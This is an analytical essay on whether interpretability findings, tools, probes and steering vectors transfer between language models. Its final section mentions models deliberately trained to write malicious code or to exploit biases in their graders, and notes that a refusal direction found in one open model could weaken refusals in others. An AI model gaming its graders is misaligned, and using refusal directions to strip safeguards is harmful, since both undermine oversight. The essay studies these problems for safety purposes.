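A finding can hold in a model with a different design and still save researchers little work. If finding a circuit in one model takes a month and confirming it in a second takes three weeks, premise 4 is true but hardly matters. How much work researchers save depends on what they reuse, which may be software, a method, a finding about a particular model, or a trained tool such as a probe.

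### Software for a standard block

To patch an activation, a researcher's code has to locate it in the program that runs the model, and developers organise these programs differently. In Hugging Face Transformers, the usual library for open models, GPT-2's list of blocks is called "transformer.h" and Llama's is called "model.layers". *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes two ways to handle these differences. TransformerLens, an older tool, rewrites each model in a common format. The same script then works on every model, but somebody has to write new model code for each architecture, and the numbers it produces may differ slightly from the original's. NNsight runs the developer's own code, so it reproduces the original numbers exactly, but researchers still have to deal with different names in different models.

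Dumas's library nnterp, which is built on NNsight, gives corresponding parts of more than 50 models the same names. It works on models with a standard layout: a table of token vectors, a numbered list of layers that each have an attention part and a feed-forward part, a final normalisation, and an output matrix. If a new model has this layout but uses unfamiliar names, the researcher only has to supply a short list of them. When the model loads, nnterp checks, among other things, that activations have the right shape, that attention weights sum to one, and that interventions change the output.

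Attention patterns take more work to access because the researcher has to find the line in the developer's code that computes them and write a function to read them there. That function may stop working if a later release renames a variable. Dumas lists 26 model classes as working with nnterp, but four still lacked full support for attention patterns, including the class for OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

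Many designs from late 2026 don't have the standard layout. The implicit weights of a linear-attention layer needn't sum to one, so a layer that works correctly could fail a check that they do. In Hy4, which has four residual streams, "the output of layer 30" could mean one stream or all four, and in GLM-5.4 it could mean the first pass or the second. Researchers have to settle such questions before they can reuse code written for the standard layout.

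Mistakes here can also go unnoticed. After one update of Transformers, the layers of Llama and Qwen models returned their activations directly instead of as the first item in a list. A script that still took the first item would get only the activations for the first text in a batch, with no error message. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, though nnterp's checks caught it on the first day. A bug like this could easily be mistaken for a difference between two models.

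### A method tried on another developer's model

In July 2026 Gurnee and a team at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. It lists the words that a model is in a position to say, now or later, at an intermediate layer. For each layer *ℓ*, the team computed

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*)

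The fraction is a table of how much each entry of the final vector at token *t*′ changes when one nudges each entry of the layer's vector at token *t*. The average covers 1,000 texts and every pair of tokens in which *t*′ is the same as *t* or later. The readout for a vector *h* is then

scores = *W*(out) Norm(*J* *h*)

where *W*(out) is the model's final matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and also a direction in the layer that makes the model more likely to say it.

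Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy an unrelated sentence while working out 3² − 2. A readout of the model's layers showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, though the model wrote neither. When asked to think of a sport and name it, the model answered "Soccer". After the researchers swapped its internal direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". These directions carry only about 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the model's representation of a concept. But swapping that part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest. The researchers conclude that the model has a small workspace of concepts that it can report and reason with, alongside much more processing that it can't report.

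Most of the results in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* come from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team confirmed the key ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but Anthropic developed those models too. As an outside check, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and two colleagues used an advance draft to repeat some of the experiments on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. Their results appear in the paper's *External commentary* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

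| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the concept that the model is about to report | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Reading and swapping concepts in multilingual prompts | Replicated |
| Prompts with typing errors | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Inconclusive |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

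The two-step questions are prompts like "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". If the model first works out "France", then swapping its internal direction for "France" with the one for another country should change the capital it names. This swap had a weak effect in Qwen, and swapping "Paris" worked better throughout. The "France" swap may have worked only because its direction is related to the one for "Paris", in which case the experiment doesn't show that Qwen takes two steps.

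Nanda considers the core claims replicated and thinks the failures may come from mistakes in the replication or from Qwen being a weaker model. That is reasonable, but the evidence from Qwen still supports the existence of something like a workspace better than the more detailed claims about what the workspace does. The arithmetic failure matters most, because hidden intermediate results are among the main reasons to care about a workspace.

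The replication also found something new in Qwen, whose vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. Several that mean roughly "what does this mean" appeared in the readout on ambiguous sentences. When the researchers steered the model away from them, it more often missed puns and failed to continue a rhyme. Nanda calls this preliminary, and suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have similar concepts that the lens can't find because no single token names them. If so, a concept missing from a model's readout may still be present in the model.

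Applying the method to another model took little work or computation. A coding agent that had the paper did most of the work well, and ten texts worked almost as well as 1,000. The computation for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight GPUs with four texts. Testing the result needed more human attention, because the researchers had to write new questions that Qwen could answer without writing out its reasoning.

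### What two code models have in common

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) splits the question of whether a finding in one model holds in another into parts that can have different answers. Wilam compares two models of computer code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 programming constructs in Python and 57 in Rust. Testing both models on both languages makes it possible to separate differences between languages from differences between models.

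For each construct, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote prompts that all contain it but vary in other ways, and kept the neurons that were active on every one. Other prompts used the same word in a different role, for example "for" in a comment. The construct's score is

neurons active for the construct but not the word ÷ neurons active for the construct

If 100 neurons are active for the loop and 70 of them are also active for the word, the score is 0.3.

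Constructs that scored high in one model tended to score high in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the scores peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in the Qwen model and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in the DeepSeek model, and each model used about the same layers for both languages. For constructs such as "import" and "break", the number of active neurons rose sharply at layers 2 and 3 in Qwen but stayed near zero until layers 10 to 12 in DeepSeek. In both models, Rust constructs scored two to three times as high as Python ones.

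Wilam advises reusing the list of constructs but measuring the layers again, because a probe that works at layer 18 in Qwen would be well past DeepSeek's peak. Pythia and Mamba, which learned from the same text, have matching features at similar relative depths. Wilam's two models did not learn from the same text, so similar training data may explain why features stay at similar depths.

The agreement on constructs is also far from complete. In Qwen, simple Python keywords such as "import" and "pass" averaged 0.31, more than three times the score for loops and other control structures. In DeepSeek, the same keywords averaged 0.14, slightly below the control structures.

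Some of the difference in location might come from the measurement. Wilam counted a neuron as active if the absolute value of its output exceeded 0.5, in every layer of both models. If one model has larger activations in its early layers, more of its neurons will count as active there, whatever they represent. Repeating the count with a threshold fitted to each layer would test this. The causal evidence is also thin. Wilam removed neurons only in Qwen and only for Python, testing seven constructs and getting a clear result for four. With only two models, nobody can tell whether a difference between them comes from their training data, design or random seeds.

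### Moving probes and steering vectors

A probe is a direction used to detect a concept. Its dot product with a model's activation gives a score, and a high score means the concept is probably present. A steering vector is a direction added to the activation to make the model express the concept. Researchers often use the same direction for both, although the best direction for detecting a concept isn't necessarily the best for steering.

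Suppose a model represents true statements by raising two entries of the activation by 1 each. The entries otherwise vary independently, the first with a variance of 1 and the second with a variance of 9. The best steering vector is (1, 1), the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. The best probe divides each entry of that difference by the variance of the corresponding activation entry, which gives (1, 0.11). The second weight is small because noise makes that entry a less reliable sign of whether a statement is true.

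Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested probing and steering in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared steering vectors at strengths that equally disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe's direction changed the models' answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as steering with the difference in averages.

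They then moved directions between the three models with linear maps fitted on Wikipedia text that had no labels for the concepts. A steering vector *δ* is a change in the activation, so it moves from model A to model B by the forward map:

*δ*ᴮ = *M*(A→B) *δ*ᴬ

A probe turns an activation into a score, so it needs the map in the other direction. One translates B's activation into A's space and applies A's probe there:

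*w*ᴬ · (*M*(B→A) *h*ᴮ) = (*M*(B→A)ᵀ *w*ᴬ) · *h*ᴮ

The expression in brackets on the right is the probe for model B.

Sadeghi and Becker measured a probe by the chance that it scores a random example of the concept above a random non-example. Guessing gives 0.5. If the target model's own probe reaches 0.97 and the transferred one 0.90, the transferred probe keeps 0.40/0.47, or 85 per cent, of the performance above chance. For truthfulness and sentiment, across six ordered pairs of models, transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent. Transferred steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the target's own vectors, and in 11 of the 12 cases they kept less than the probe did. For a third concept, "unknown", probes kept 89 to 96 per cent and steering vectors 30 to 79 per cent. Steering towards this concept makes a model more likely to decline to answer.

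So a researcher can expect a transferred probe to work fairly well between these families, and a transferred steering vector to work less well. The comparison between probes and steering vectors is less certain. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive under rules Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, and the cases aren't independent because the same three models appear in all of them. The maps also fitted text about the concepts less well than ordinary text, so part of the loss may come from the maps rather than from a difference between the models. Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that the text used to fit the map affects the result.

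Earlier experiments mostly stayed within one model family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that a transferred vector could make a model answer in a chosen language without being instructed to. This worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with better results for more common languages. Vectors for following format instructions transferred less well. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits its map on the models' final matrices, so it needs no text. Vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters steered the 8-billion-parameter model, usually with effects similar to those of the original vectors. The method depends on the two models' final matrices having a similar geometry.

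*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes finding vectors in a small model, where experiments take less compute, and using them to steer a large one. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tries a stricter kind of map, a rotation, on directions from the Jacobian lens. It fits the rotation on some concepts, then uses it to steer another model towards concepts left out of the fitting.

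These transfers save less work than they seem to. A researcher can run texts already labelled for sentiment or truthfulness through the new model and compute a fresh direction in minutes. A transferred direction is more useful when the labels depend on the model itself, as they do for "unknown". Whether a question counts as unknown depends on which answers the model gets wrong, and the three models agreed only moderately on that. But steering vectors for "unknown" were among the least reliable to transfer. The researcher also still needs some labelled examples from the new model to test whether a transferred tool works there.

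### Where the labour lies

Interpretation has been difficult even for a team that studied one model and knew its design completely, which suggests that differences in design are not the main obstacle. In 2025, Anthropic traced circuits in its own Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced the model's feed-forward layers with a dictionary of features and, for each prompt, drew a graph of the features that led to the answer. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding the circuits took them a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. If every attempt took three hours and one in four succeeded, they would spend 12 hours for each prompt they explained.

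The researchers already knew the model's design, so the hours they spent on each prompt went into working out what the features represent, grouping them, and testing the resulting account with interventions. A standard design across the industry would have saved other teams work by letting them reuse the software, but it wouldn't have made this analysis any faster.

Findings from an earlier model could shorten the work if the same features and circuits recur, because a researcher who already knows what an induction head does needn't work it out again. To measure how much time this saves, one could give the same researchers a second model, let half of them use notes on the first, and time both groups. The notes would have to list the prompts each circuit covers, since a circuit can fail on a variant of its task. The figures from 2025 can't show how much time is saved because they come from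 a single model.

Trott considers the objection that if software can quickly find circuits in any new model, nobody needs to generalise from old ones. Trott replies that researchers would still need terms for describing how models resemble each other, and that a theory that predicts the resemblances would itself be a sign of progress. This is a good defence of the theory but not of premise 4, which is about saving work. The less work it takes to start again, the less an old finding can save. The Jacobian lens is already an example, because a coding agent can build a new one for each model, so nobody needs to translate the old one.

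### What nine models can show

Interpretability papers often study a few models and draw conclusions about language models in general. Trott asks what justifies this. A trained model depends on its architecture, its starting weights and its data, and a finding might hold when one of these changes but not when another does. Researchers should therefore say which population of models a claim covers and in what respect those models are alike.

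Besides function, Trott compares parts of different models by their position, timing in training, relations to other parts, and region of weight space. Induction heads match well across models on all of these except weight space, and tend to sit at similar relative depths. Trott suggests this is because their job is defined by tokens, the units that the model processes, and directly helps predict the next one. By the same reasoning, a part that tracks repeated tokens is a better candidate to recur in other models than one that matches a human category such as "honesty".

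Trott's study of previous-token heads (1-back heads) in Pythia found that the heads' timing was more consistent than their position. The curves showing how attention to the previous token grew during training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. Pairs of larger models were more alike than pairs of smaller ones. But even among seeds of the smallest model, the heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

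These results cover nine seeds at each of four sizes, and elementary statistics limits what nine models can show. Suppose a share *q* of all models has a certain part. The chance that nine independently drawn models all have it is *q*⁹. If *q* is 0.717, this chance is 0.05, so a result of nine out of nine wouldn't be very surprising even if more than a quarter of models lacked the part. At 95 per cent confidence, the share without it could be as high as

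1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 0.28

or 28 per cent. To bring this limit below 5 per cent, researchers would need to find the part in 59 models out of 59.

The calculation assumes independent draws, but published models aren't independent, because developers copy one another's designs and often train on similar text. If nine models come from three recipes, and models from the same recipe always agree, they count as only three draws. The limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63 per cent. Trott adds that the models available for study exist because of particular research or commercial interests, so they aren't a representative sample of possible models.

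Trott's seeds are closer to independent draws, but they come from a narrow population of Pythia models of a given size, all trained on the same data. Finding 1-back heads in all nine seeds would support expecting them in another Pythia seed, but would not by itself be evidence about Llama. There is reason to expect them in Llama because they help predict text and because other teams have found the induction circuits that depend on them. Without such reasons to expect a component, finding it in nine Pythia models is weak evidence that other models have it.

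### Reusing safety checks

Shared parts could make models safer because developers and auditors could reuse checks from one model on another. Outsiders can't inspect the internals of a closed model, but they can study open ones and publish what they find. If the closed model has the same parts, its developer could use a published probe for deception or look for a known warning sign with little extra work. A regulator could also ask every developer to run the same test and compare the results.

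The strongest reason to doubt that findings carry over is that dangerous behaviour may depend on what is peculiar to one model. Models that learn from similar text may share grammar and facts, but developers differ in how they train a model to act as an assistant, and much of what matters for safety comes from that stage. Anthropic's work on the Jacobian lens gives some evidence of this. The base model already had a workspace, but it needed further training before the assistant's own reactions, such as concern about safety, appeared there while the model was still reading a user's message. The features that Jiralerspong and Bricken found for political positions and for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text also seemed to be specific to single models. Checking only the parts that models share would miss anything of this kind.

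One reply is that a method can work in other models even if the behaviour it finds is absent from them. The Jacobian lens scores every token in the vocabulary, so researchers don't have to know in advance what to look for. Anthropic's team trained one model to write malicious code and another to exploit biases in the systems that graded it. "Secretly" and "trick" appeared in the first model's readout, and "reward" and "bias" in the second's. But the team had trained these behaviours in deliberately, which may leave unusually obvious traces. Nanda expects the lens to miss some important things and to produce false positives, and recommends it more for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

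Another reply is to study a few important models directly, as Olah and colleagues suggested doing if universality failed. This would avoid most of the problems of transferring findings between models, but new versions arrive quickly, as MiniMax's did in 2026. If each version takes longer to study than it stays in use, researchers have to rely on earlier findings whether or not they trust them.

Reuse also carries risks. Someone who finds a direction that controls refusal in one open model may be able to weaken refusals in others. And if many developers adopt the same check, they will all miss the same problems.

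When developers use a probe built for one model on another, its positive results are easier to check than its negative ones. If the probe flags something, someone can look at the text and the model's behaviour, and a false alarm only wastes time. If it flags nothing, the new model may be harmless, or it may represent the behaviour in a way the probe can't detect. Developers can tell which only by testing the probe on known examples of the behaviour in the new model, and for rare and dangerous behaviour they may have few examples or none.
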